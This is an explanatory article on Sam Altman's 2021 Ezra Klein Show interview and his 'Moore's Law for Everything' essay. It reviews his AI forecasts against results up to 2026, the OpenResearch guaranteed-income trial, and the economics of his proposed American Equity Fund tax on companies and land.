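# Sam Altman on The Ezra Klein Show (2021): AI, trillionaires and political power

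## The interview and the essay behind it

"Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power" is an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, an interview podcast from the opinion section of The New York Times. It lasts about 70 minutes and came out on 11 June 2021, seventeen months before the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Times ran it again in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release.

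Klein, a political journalist and Times columnist, was using his show that year to judge how far to believe claims from people in the AI industry. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015 and which capped its investors' profits. He had also been president of Y Combinator, which funds technology startups, from 2014 to 2019.

Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything", published on 16 March 2021, prompted the interview. Bownds (2021), in *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power*, quotes Klein as saying he was drawn to Altman's "effort to try and imagine the political consequences of true artificial intelligence". Engineers often wrote about what AI would be able to do, but Altman also proposed a tax.

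### AI in June 2021

OpenAI's most advanced product at the time was GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. It continued whatever text a user typed in, and developers steered it by including a few examples of what they wanted. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), published nine days after Altman's essay, reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. The applications were modest, such as one that summarized customer complaints, one that searched help pages, and one that supplied dialogue for a character in an interactive story.

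A model that predicts text does not necessarily do what its user wants, and GPT-3 often produced falsehoods or abuse. OpenAI began to address this in January 2021 by releasing an early model that followed instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method. People wrote examples of good responses, and other people ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training of the language model. Reviewers preferred the answers of an instruction-following model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But OpenAI made such models its default only in January 2022, so listeners in June 2021 had access to little that looked like a replacement for a lawyer or a doctor.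 Altman was arguing from a trend, and Altman (2021) wrote in the essay that existing systems were "still primitive", "but the trendlines are clear."

Altman was referring to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Buyers could therefore get twice the computing power for the same money every two years. Altman extended this idea to prices in general, imagining housing, education, food and clothing each becoming half as expensive every two years for decades. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $31 after ten years and about $1 after twenty.

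AI should lower prices because it reduces marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit of something. A law firm that wants to read twice as many contracts must pay for roughly twice as many hours of lawyers' time. Training an AI model is expensive, but it only has to be done once, and each further contract costs only the computing needed to run the model. When several companies offer such models, competition pushes the price of the work down towards that small cost and puts pressure on the wages of people who sell the same work.

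Economists divide income between labor, the people paid for their work, and capital, the owners of companies, land and other assets. If a model does what an employee used to do, the money that went to wages goes to the model's owner, or to customers through lower prices. Altman expected both to happen on a large scale. The size of the shift depends on how general the AI becomes. OpenAI's stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, rather than one narrow task. The term has never had a precise definition. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, Altman called it "weakly defined" and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields.

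### From basic income to shares in the economy

Altman had been thinking about how to divide the proceeds for five years before the essay. In January 2016, he advertised in *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) for a researcher to spend five years studying a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He was "fairly confident" that some version of it would come to the whole country as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created new wealth. He wanted to know whether people with a guaranteed income would play video games or make new things, be happy, and create more economic value than they received. He left the effect on the cost of living out of the study.

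The project began with a small pilot, which Fortune (2016) reported would include fewer than 100 people over six to twelve months. The research lab OpenResearch began the full trial in November 2020 and made payments until October 2023. Altman and OpenAI together contributed more than $24 million, according to The 19th (2024), though the lab runs independently of both.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a lottery assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. Participants were between 21 and 40, came from Illinois or Texas, and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. At the end, 96% of participants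 were still answering the surveys, an unusually high share that makes the comparison between the groups more reliable.

People who got the larger sum worked somewhat less. In the July 2024 results, which OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* summarizes, their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, their labor market participation was 2.0 percentage points lower, and they worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. A September 2025 revision increased the income gap to $1,800 a year and the participation gap to 3.9 points. Vivalt and colleagues now estimate that for every dollar handed out, the recipient's other income fell by about 16 cents and the whole household's by about 29 cents, because partners also cut their hours. These losses are relative to the comparison group, since income rose in both groups over the three years as the country came out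 of the pandemic.

Recipients added more time to leisure than to any other activity. They did not find better jobs, and although they showed more interest in starting a business, they were no more likely to start one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* gives a more favorable reading by splitting the sample by age. People in their twenties worked almost two hours less a week and put most of that time into education, while no effect on employment appeared among those aged 30 to 40. That reading may be right, but Vivalt and colleagues call the evidence on education only suggestive, and they found no significant change in the number of degrees earned.

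Employment results from other American trials look better. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized trials with published employment results, in which the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave money to 500 people or more, and a trial as large and long as OpenResearch's should count for more than several small ones.

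The results on happiness, which Altman had asked about, were discouraging. Well-being improved in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group. In *New Research*, where one of the trial's economists collects its papers, Miller reports the same pattern for stress and food security, and no improvement in physical health. Recipients spent at least $300 a month more, mainly on housing, food and cars, but they also borrowed more, and their net worth hardly changed.

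OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on politics bears on the argument Altman would later have with Klein. An extra $12,000 a year did not significantly change whether people voted, which party they supported or what policies they favored, so the study provides no evidence that money alone makes poorer citizens a stronger political force. But the payments came from nonprofits, and the researchers think people may respond politically when they can credit the government for a gain. A government dividend might therefore work differently.

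The trial also leaves open how the payment would work in the economy Altman was concerned about, where wages have collapsed and everybody receives it at once. This is the largest question, and no trial of this kind could settle it. The trial gave a supplement to young people who could still find work at the going wage.

None of these results existed when Altman wrote the essay or spoke with Klein, and by then he had moved from cash towards ownership. In November 2017 he proposed in *American Equity*, a post on his blog, that every adult citizen should receive a yearly share of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars and reach 10–20% of GDP by the time GDP per person had doubled. Quartz reported the idea in the context of wealth concentration nearing pre-First World War levels. Altman's model was the joint-stock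 company, which gets many people to work toward the same goal by giving each of them a stake. He was vague about funding, though a footnote suggested taxing capital and labor at the same rates and perhaps replacing some existing aid programs.

The 2021 essay kept the stake and supplied the funding, through an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies and private land and pay every adult citizen. Altman built it on three claims:

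1. AI will create enormous wealth, because once it is powerful enough to join the workforce the price of many kinds of labor will fall towards zero, and the cost of goods and services will follow.
2. The world will change so fast and so much that policy has to change just as drastically to spread this wealth and let more people live as they want.
3. If society gets both of these right, living standards can rise more than they ever have.

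The third claim depends on the other two. The first is a forecast, which Altman backed with a timetable that runs from AI that reads legal documents within five years to AI that does almost everything some decades later. The second is about what a government should do, and leaves open whether any government will do it. At a seminar early the following year, published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman told the audience to take the technological predictions seriously but said that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

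### The conversation

Klein opened with the forecast and did little to dispute it. Altman had promised enough wealth for everyone "if we as a society manage it responsibly," and Klein focused on that condition in his notes to the episode, The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*. He wrote that whether AI led to plenty for all or to a new feudalism would depend on how wealth, power and dignity were distributed, which made it a political question.

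Altman and Klein discussed the proposed taxes, who was funding AI development, what business models the systems would serve, and whether a society should allow trillionaires. They also discussed how AI might change the balance between countries, what a global body to govern it could look like, and whether Klein himself was just "energy flowing through a neural network". Klein argued that people on the left who welcome technology would have to commit to a radical politics of equality.

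Altman and Klein largely agreed on the main point. Both thought that AI could create great wealth, and neither thought that the market alone would share it out acceptably. In the essay's first paragraph, Altman wrote that without a change in policy most people would end up worse off than they are today. He had also linked wealth to power before the interview, writing in the 2017 post that automation would by default "concentrate wealth (and therefore power) in a tiny number of hands".

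Altman's plan needs a legislature to pass the tax while it still can, and he and Klein disagreed about how likely that was. Altman expected the plan to be popular, and thought politicians who took it up early would become popular too. Klein argued that wealth and power were already shifting, and that by the time AI had produced the fortunes worth taxing, their owners would be able to stop the tax. He asked whether such people would accept it willingly or "fight it tooth-and-nail". Altman had no developed answer. When the economist Anton Korinek asked him at the GovAI seminar what would make redistributing ownership politically feasible, Altman said he knew too little about the subject to do more than guess. His guess was that the public was ready for a real change.

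Altman's recommended reading for listeners included "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that nobody controls. One competitor gives up something it values to get ahead, the others have to follow or lose, and everyone ends up worse off although no one wanted it. Alexander hopes that people will one day build a superintelligence that shares their values and is strong enough to end such contests. That comes close to OpenAI's ambition, but the essay's argument also supports Klein's side. An AI company that gave away its profits while its rivals kept theirs would fall behind. Even an owner who sincerely favors sharing the wealth therefore has a reason to wait for a law that binds everyone, and meanwhile to keep accumulating the power that could block it.

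## What Altman expected of AI

### The argument from scale

Klein began by asking what AI could already do, and why a program that predicts the next word should count as intelligent. In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, a transcript of the interview, Altman said a smart agent has to understand what is going on in the world, think of new things and act to reach its goals. Building one required an algorithm that could learn, and a neural network (a program made of many adjustable numbers) that could hold the knowledge and reason with it. Both existed by 2021, so Altman thought "the biggest miracle" was "already behind us". Networks had kept improving as researchers made them larger and trained them with more computing power, and he saw "no obvious upper limit".

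Klein thought the results still looked like mimicry. Altman compared the process to the way a child learns, by expecting something, being wrong and adjusting, with adults correcting the child less and less often. The comparison is partly convincing, because a model will predict text about tax law better if it has picked up some tax law, so prediction can produce real knowledge. But "no obvious upper limit" means only that nobody had found a limit yet.

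Altman guessed that AI models and their capabilities were growing by "10X per year". Over ten years, that rate would give a factor of ten billion, compared with 32 under Moore's law, which doubles every two years. With growth like that, he said, one general model might be good at everything, making separate medical and legal versions unnecessary.

Measured growth has been slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by about ten million, which is a thousandth of Altman's figure but still about 300,000 times what Moore's law gives. Altman was talking about model size rather than computing power, but size has grown even more slowly, because developers have used some of the added computing power to train models on more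 text.

Better chips account for only a small part of the increase. According to Epoch AI, the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, roughly the pace of Moore's law, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together these produce the fivefold annual growth. It has continued mainly because companies kept multiplying their spending, which they cannot do indefinitely.

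In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence rather than multiplying it by ten. He had told Klein to assume that an exponential curve will keep going, and recalled walking through San Francisco just before the pandemic among people who had not noticed the curve of infections. But epidemics slow down once they run short of people to infect. Altman accepted that AI would hit limits too, and said nobody knew where.

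By early 2022 he was less confident that size would be enough. At the GovAI seminar he said that scaling up language models alone was not the most likely path to AGI, and that current techniques would need new ideas. This later view has held up better than what he told Klein. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

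### The forecasts and their record

Klein asked Altman about the next twenty years, then suggested ten when Altman found twenty too hard. Altman said that in ten years people would have chatbots that worked as experts in any field and could also carry out tasks, such as drafting a contract, diagnosing an illness, booking a flight, making a short film or writing a program.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
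|---|---|---|
| AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | March 2026 | Met |
| Chatbots work as experts in any field and carry out tasks | June 2031 | Largely met where a computer can check the result |
| AI does most repetitive work and some creative work | June 2031 | Met for some creative work only |
| AI does assembly-line work | March 2031 | Open |
| AI makes new scientific discoveries | After 2031 | Met early, in mathematics |
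| AI does almost everything | After 2031 | Open |

Altman's medical forecast has come true by a wide margin. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Because the patients were simulated, the study measures skill at diagnosis but not what happens when sick people act on the advice.

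For expert work in general, the evaluation nonprofit METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

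Everyday work inside AI companies looks harder still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI recorded and 41 times those Google recorded. The company data are the better guide to Altman's forecast, because he promised systems that would "go accomplish things" for people, and people's requests are rarely as tidy as a test. Even so, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled in seven months, so his forecast for 2031 has a good chance of proving right.

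Altman was wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. He expected it to read documents first, then work in factories, and make discoveries only in the decades after that. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, as described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

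Mathematics probably came early because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can immediately check the result, as it can with a proof or a program. A factory job requires a working body, and a new research direction may take years to show results. Only a year before the Riemann proof, Altman described AI's contributions to science as "very tiny things" in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Earlier in 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had correctly predicted that systems with novel insights would arrive in 2026. He also thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027.

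Altman has recently been inconsistent about whether AI has reached the singularity, a hypothetical point at which it improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said in July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quoted him as saying that humanity was "on the eve" of it. Neither remark is very useful as a forecast, because there is no agreed threshold for the singularity.

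His attitude toward AI progress has changed more clearly. In the 2021 essay, he called the AI revolution unstoppable and expected smart machines to speed it up by helping to build smarter ones. In the December interview, he said he was not very confident that this process could run at full speed without something going wrong for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it goes.

### A mind as a physical network

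Klein asked how Altman would explain it if they met in twenty years and none of this had happened. Altman said he would point to small technical problems. If it had still not happened in a hundred years, he would conclude that he had been wrong about something basic, and that there was "some magic" to being human that physics does not cover.

Altman reasoned that a person is energy flowing through a neural network, which takes in perceptions, processes them and moves muscles. In his view, the feeling of being a self in control is a side effect. If that is right, a big enough computer could run the same process. When Klein suggested that learning by prediction might reach a limit, Altman replied that this way of learning works for Klein.

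This is a good argument that machine intelligence is possible, at least for anyone who accepts that the mind is physical. It is little help in predicting when machine intelligence will arrive or whether the methods of 2021 will lead to it. Altman also made the test harsher than it needs to be, because a century without AGI could equally result from a ban, a lack of money or a brain too intricate to copy in practice, none of which would require magic.

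Klein also asked why anyone should want the intelligence to be general. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who wondered why a robot that digs ditches should know about baseball. Altman answered mainly that general systems could produce new knowledge. A narrow system might match a human doctor, but he wanted one that could cure all diseases, and he thought this would require combining expertise from more fields than any person or team can hold in mind. He added that somebody would build general systems anyway.

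Klein also raised a concern he had heard from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had told him that AI able to suffer would arrive long before AI with general intelligence, and that people would make endless copies of it and treat them as tools. Altman said he worried about this "a lot". He thought an AI that gets negative rewards in reinforcement learning might feel pain to a very limited degree, and that running millions or billions of copies could add up to a great deal of pain. He took some comfort from his belief that the most likely path to AGI did not involve many copies.

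That comfort has not lasted. In February 2025, Altman's *Three Observations* asked readers to imagine a million AI software engineers at work, and reinforcement learning is behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. In training, a negative reward is a number that changes the network's settings, and it is still unknown whether it involves any feeling. But Altman cannot easily dismiss the worry that it does, because he believes that human pain also arises in a network with no real self behind it.

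Altman hoped that people would become kinder as they became wiser, and mentioned that many of his friends had turned vegetarian. Klein answered that greater ability had allowed people to mistreat far more animals than before, by using antibiotics to keep them alive in sheds.

### From cheap answers to cheap goods

Altman based the economic part of his forecast on AI's low marginal cost. In the interview, he compared a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and a programmer who charges $200 with a trained model that might do the same work for a few cents of electricity. Even highly skilled workers would then lose much of their bargaining power.

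The price of AI has indeed fallen quickly. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost one cent in five years. But people move on to stronger models and give them longer jobs. According to OpenAI's November report, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

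Cheap labor also has a limited effect on the price of a finished product. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 pays for labor and $40 for materials, energy, land and profit. If labor became free, the price would fall to $40 but no further. If prices halved every two years, as in Altman's slogan, the product would reach $40 in less than three years.

Altman's partial answer was that labor is also a large part of what suppliers charge. If $24 of the remaining $40 pays for work done by miners, truck drivers and machine builders, robots could bring the price down to $16, and the same could happen further up the supply chain. The remaining cost would be for things that labor cannot make more of, above all land. His example was a house built "on land you already own" by robots that other robots had built, using solar power and materials found on the site. But in an expensive city, land is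 much of what a buyer pays for. By 2025 he was writing that the price of land might rise dramatically even as most goods got cheaper.

#### Zoning and liability

Klein pressed Altman on housing, health care and higher education, the three things that younger Americans struggle most to afford. Klein said housing is mainly a problem of zoning, the local rules on what owners may build. Altman agreed that technology was "necessary, but not sufficient". He criticized San Francisco for blocking affordable homes and suggested that people could build cheaply in other cities. Klein replied that when he felt skeptical about technology, he too told people that the problem was a lack of political will. Altman then pointed to remote work, a technology that already lets people leave cities that refuse to build.

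Altman has since come close to conceding on housing. When Cowen asked in Conversations with Tyler how soon AI would lower rents and home prices, Altman said it had no direct way to do so anytime soon. He was more hopeful about health care, where he expected cures and cheap treatments to replace expensive care for chronic illness, and said he would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade. Cowen expected people to spend more on health care and live longer. Klein had made a similar point in 2021, saying that even 40% of GDP might be a fair price if everyone could live in good health to 200.

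Klein saw a different obstacle in law and medicine. People pay a lawyer partly for the answer and partly for protection if they are sued, and courts and regulators decide when an AI's answer gives the same protection. AI might therefore be able to do the job long before people can safely rely on it. Altman expected a hybrid, in which a human lawyer still signs off but works 10 or 100 times as efficiently, without today's staff of researchers. Klein thought this plausible and pointed out that it would mean less upheaval. The law has been slow to adapt, as Klein predicted. In late 2025 Altman was still asking for conversations with an AI doctor or lawyer to have the same legal privacy as conversations with a human one.

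#### Cost disease

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, raised the broader objection of cost disease at the GovAI seminar. Cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described, is the tendency of services that depend on human time to become more expensive relative to other goods. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, but a barber has to earn roughly what other jobs pay. When factories become more productive and raise wages, haircuts therefore get more expensive. Gale expected health care and education to resist Moore's law too, because both involve so much human contact.

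He suggested that Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in just half of the economy. That would be an enormous change, but far short of the slogan. If $1,000 of spending were split evenly between the two halves of the economy and wages stayed constant, then after twenty years the improving half would cost about $16 and the other half still $500, or $516 in total. If everything halved in price every two years, the total would be about $1.

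Altman did not answer Gale on this directly, though the essay contains a possible reply. If AI doctors and teachers do the work themselves, health care and education stop depending on human time. But cost disease will remain wherever people still want a human to do the work, and Altman expects this demand to continue. He told the seminar that many future jobs would exist because customers want a human connection, and he told Cowen that patients may prefer a human doctor even when the AI is better.

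It also depends on rising wages elsewhere, so it could still weaken if AI pushed wages down across the economy. Displaced workers would then compete to cut hair and look after patients, and those services would get cheaper too. But prices would be falling because people were earning less, which is the outcome Altman's fund is meant to protect them from.

#### Jobs so far

Altman told Klein that earlier technological revolutions had always created new jobs and that people's appetite for "ever sillier kinds of status" would do so again, but he allowed that this time might be different. So far, job losses have been concentrated among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. ABC News also reported thousands of job cuts in 2026 that employers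 attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines, though employers may have other reasons for blaming AI. The gap among young workers fits Altman's description of a lawyer who keeps the clients but no longer needs researchers, since junior staff usually do the research.

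## The plan to tax companies and land

Altman wanted to tax companies and land, the two assets he expected to hold most of the wealth AI would create. Under the American Equity Fund, each company above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of its market value every year in its own shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive shares and dollars each year and could spend them on anything. Altman offered the plan as a "conversation starter" and left parts of it open, including the valuation at which the company tax would begin.

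### Why companies and land

Governments have traditionally dealt with inequality by taxing high incomes more heavily. Altman thought this would work much worse once AI produced most basic goods and services, because many of the remaining jobs would have little market value. Gale partly agreed at the GovAI seminar, saying that the American income tax has been shifting from capital to labor, so raising it to pay for the effects of AI would mostly mean taxing work.

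A tax on profits would reach the owners, but Altman objected that companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. Such a tax would also collect nothing from an AI company that loses money for years, even if investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Under Altman's plan, a company worth $1 trillion would owe the fund $25 billion regardless of its reported profits, and it could pay in newly issued shares instead of cash.

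A drawback of Altman's tax is that it takes a larger share of the return from ordinary investments than from highly profitable ones. If a business returns 7% a year, a 2.5% tax on its value takes more than a third of the return. If an AI company returns 20%, the same tax takes an eighth. A profit tax takes the same proportion from both, so a government that mainly wants a share of exceptional AI fortunes would do better with one, if it could stop companies from hiding their profits.

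The case for taxing land is stronger. Altman took it from Henry George, an American political economist who proposed a land value tax in the late 1800s. Such a tax applies to the land but not the buildings on it. A city plot is valuable largely because of the employers, train lines and restaurants around it, which the owner did not create. The tax also does little economic damage, because the amount of land stays the same and nobody can move it abroad, whereas a tax on factories leads investors to build fewer of them.

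Gale also raised the option of a consumption tax. He had found in earlier work that a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production, could be more progressive than the income tax if the government combined it with a UBI. The government would avoid having to value everybody's assets. But unlike Altman's tax, it would not reach a fortune that its owner saved and passed on, as Gale acknowledged. Gale rejected the robot tax that Bill Gates had proposed. He did not know how a law could define a robot without including washing machines, and he saw no sense in taxing investment that other policies subsidize.

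### What each adult would receive

Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion and of private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would then lower them by 15%. The yearly revenue would be:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion

That comes to $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, though the essay's figure is about $13,500. Companies would pay $8,500 of the $13,600 in shares, and landowners would pay $5,100 in cash. A couple would get $27,200, a little less than the average household income in the OpenResearch trial.

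Half of this payment depends on company and land values doubling. At 2021 values, with the same 15% fall, each adult would get $6,800. Altman wrote that company values had at least doubled per decade on average over the past century, and admitted that doubling was somewhat fast for land. AI could well push both up faster. But inflation helped raise dollar values over that century, and Altman expects prices to fall. He argued that lower prices would make each dollar of the payment go further.

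The 15% fall looks too small. Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent, the rent grows by 2% a year, and investors want a return of 7%. They will pay $200,000, because a rent of 5% of the price plus 2% growth gives them 7%. If the owner must also pay 2.5% of the price in tax each year, the rent has to be 7.5% of the price, so investors will pay only about $133,000, a third less. The price would fall by 15% only if the rent had been about 14% of the original price, far more than most land earns. The same reasoning applies to shares, since handing over 2.5% of a company each year costs its holders about as much as a 2.5% tax in cash.

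| Assumption | From companies | From land | Total per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values double, then fall by 15% (Altman's) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |
| Values double, then fall by a third | about $6,700 | $4,000 | about $10,700 |
| Values do not double, and fall by 15% | $4,250 | $2,550 | $6,800 |

A larger fall in prices would not ruin the plan, but people who own land or shares when the law passes would bear most of the cost. Altman welcomed cheaper land because more people could afford it. But buyers would gain less than he suggested, because they would also pay a higher tax every year.

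Shareholders would pay through dilution, the shrinking of their portion as the company issues new shares. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 25 to the fund, the original holders' portion falls to about 97.6%. At that yearly rate, they would have about 78% after ten years and about half after 28. They could still get richer if the company grew fast enough. If it doubled in value over the ten years, a $1,000 stake would grow to about $1,560. This is why Altman wanted the tax rate to stay well below the average growth rate of companies.

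To pay $13,600, the fund would also have to give away everything it collects each year. If it kept the assets and paid out 5% of them annually, the first payment would be $680, though later ones would grow as the fund did. Either way, the amount would vary with the markets. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund for decades, and the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill. A family without wages could not easily live on an income that unsteady.

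### Avoiding the tax

Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about administering the tax. He said that if the government taxed companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a yacht does not grow in value or create runaway wealth, and that he had accepted some unfairness in exchange for a tax that was simple to administer. He said a wealth tax on people would be great but too difficult.

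Avoidance by individuals would do limited harm, because when an investor sells shares to buy gold, somebody else buys the shares and the company still owes its 2.5%. Avoidance by companies would be more serious, because a company could split into parts that each fell below the threshold, or pay its money out to shareholders. Spending $1 billion on a data center would add to a company's market value and so to next year's tax, but $1 billion paid out as dividends would escape the tax. Altman called this a larger problem than companies moving abroad, and the essay offers no remedy for it.

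For companies that move abroad, he suggested a "simple test" based on the percentage of revenue that comes from America. One version would tax a company in proportion to its American sales. A company worth $1 trillion with 40% of its revenue in America would owe 2.5% of $400 billion, or $10 billion, wherever it had its headquarters. When a seminar audience member asked how the test could be simple, Altman pointed out that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the international problems could be solved, because the United States already taxes foreign corporations on their American income. But making a foreign company issue shares to an American fund would be harder than collecting cash from it, so this part of the tax might have to be in cash.

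Private companies have no daily share price, so their value is open to dispute. Altman proposed that those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or pay it in cash. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. A 2.5% tax would have come to $30 billion on the first figure and $37.5 billion on the second. Letting the tax build up until a company went public would provide a market price, but citizens would have to wait for their shares.

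Land is similarly hard to value, because most plots sell together with the buildings on them. Altman suggested that the valuing be done either by federal assessors or by the local governments that already value property for their own taxes. If too many sales in an area came in far above or below the local estimates, the government would revalue every other property there. That check would catch a county that kept its estimates low to protect its residents. But sale prices don't show how much of a house's value is land, and Altman conceded that the government might have to tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. That would lose much of the advantage of George's land tax, because taxing buildings discourages people from building.

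Landowners would also need cash to pay the tax. On Altman's figures, a single homeowner with land worth more than about $204,000 would owe more than the $5,100 in cash paid by the fund. A retired person on a $1 million plot would owe $25,000 a year, and might have to sell the house even after selling all the shares included in the dividend.

### Limits on the rate and its timing

Altman worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, and proposed a constitutional amendment to set the range of allowed tax rates. An amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so it would protect the rate well but take a very broad coalition to pass. It would also be hard to undo, so if AI eliminated wages faster than Altman expected and a 2.5% tax raised too little for people to live on, a majority of voters could not raise the rate above the limit.

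The tax would begin at a low rate and reach 2.5% only after GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Altman wanted to soften the shock and let people get used to small payments. He noted that the last 50% of growth had taken 13 years, but expected AI to make growth extremely rapid. GDP would take about 14 years to grow by 50% at 3% a year, and a little over four years at 10%.

That timing could leave people without enough help when they needed it most. Employers can stop hiring long before the economy has grown by half, and young people in the jobs most exposed to AI have already fallen behind their peers. Falling prices could also delay the tax, because Altman's 13-year figure fits GDP that isn't adjusted for inflation. If output doubled while prices halved, that measure would not change, and the full tax would not start. The law could avoid this by adjusting GDP for price changes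 or by linking the tax rate to labor's share of income.

### Shares or cash

Altman preferred that the government hand out the shares rather than sell them and send everyone a check, because he wanted people to feel that the country's success was theirs. He asked the seminar to imagine giving someone either $3,000 or one Amazon share. If the share rose by 25%, the person with the cash would resent Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, for getting richer, while the person with the share would be pleased. Altman said about half of Americans owned no shares or land, and he doubted capitalism could last if most people had no part in its gains.

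Gale thought the choice between shares and cash would make little difference at first. But he expected people to save shares more readily than cash, and over ten or twenty years many families might build up assets for the first time. Someone who kept ten yearly payments of $8,500 would have $85,000 even if share prices did not move. OpenResearch's trial gives some indirect support for this view, because three years of cash payments hardly changed recipients' net worth.

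People without wages may not be able to save, however. An adult who had lost a job would have $5,100 in cash and would need to sell most of the shares to pay for rent and food. The buyers would be people with money to spare, so much of the ownership would return to them every year. Altman would forbid anyone to sell, pledge or borrow against future payments, which would stop a lender from buying a poor person's dividend for life, but the ban does not cover shares already received. Requiring people to keep their shares for some years would slow the transfer of ownership but also cut the usable payment to $5,100.

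Altman did not think money of either kind would be enough. When the economist Daniel Susskind asked how people living on such payments would feel that they were contributing to society, Altman called UBI "only half the solution". He said meaning or fulfillment was at least as important, and hoped people would find it in making art, games and useful things for others, and in helping to decide what values AI should have. Gale was less worried that people would drop out of work, and suggested combining a UBI with a wage subsidy or a job guarantee.

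### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

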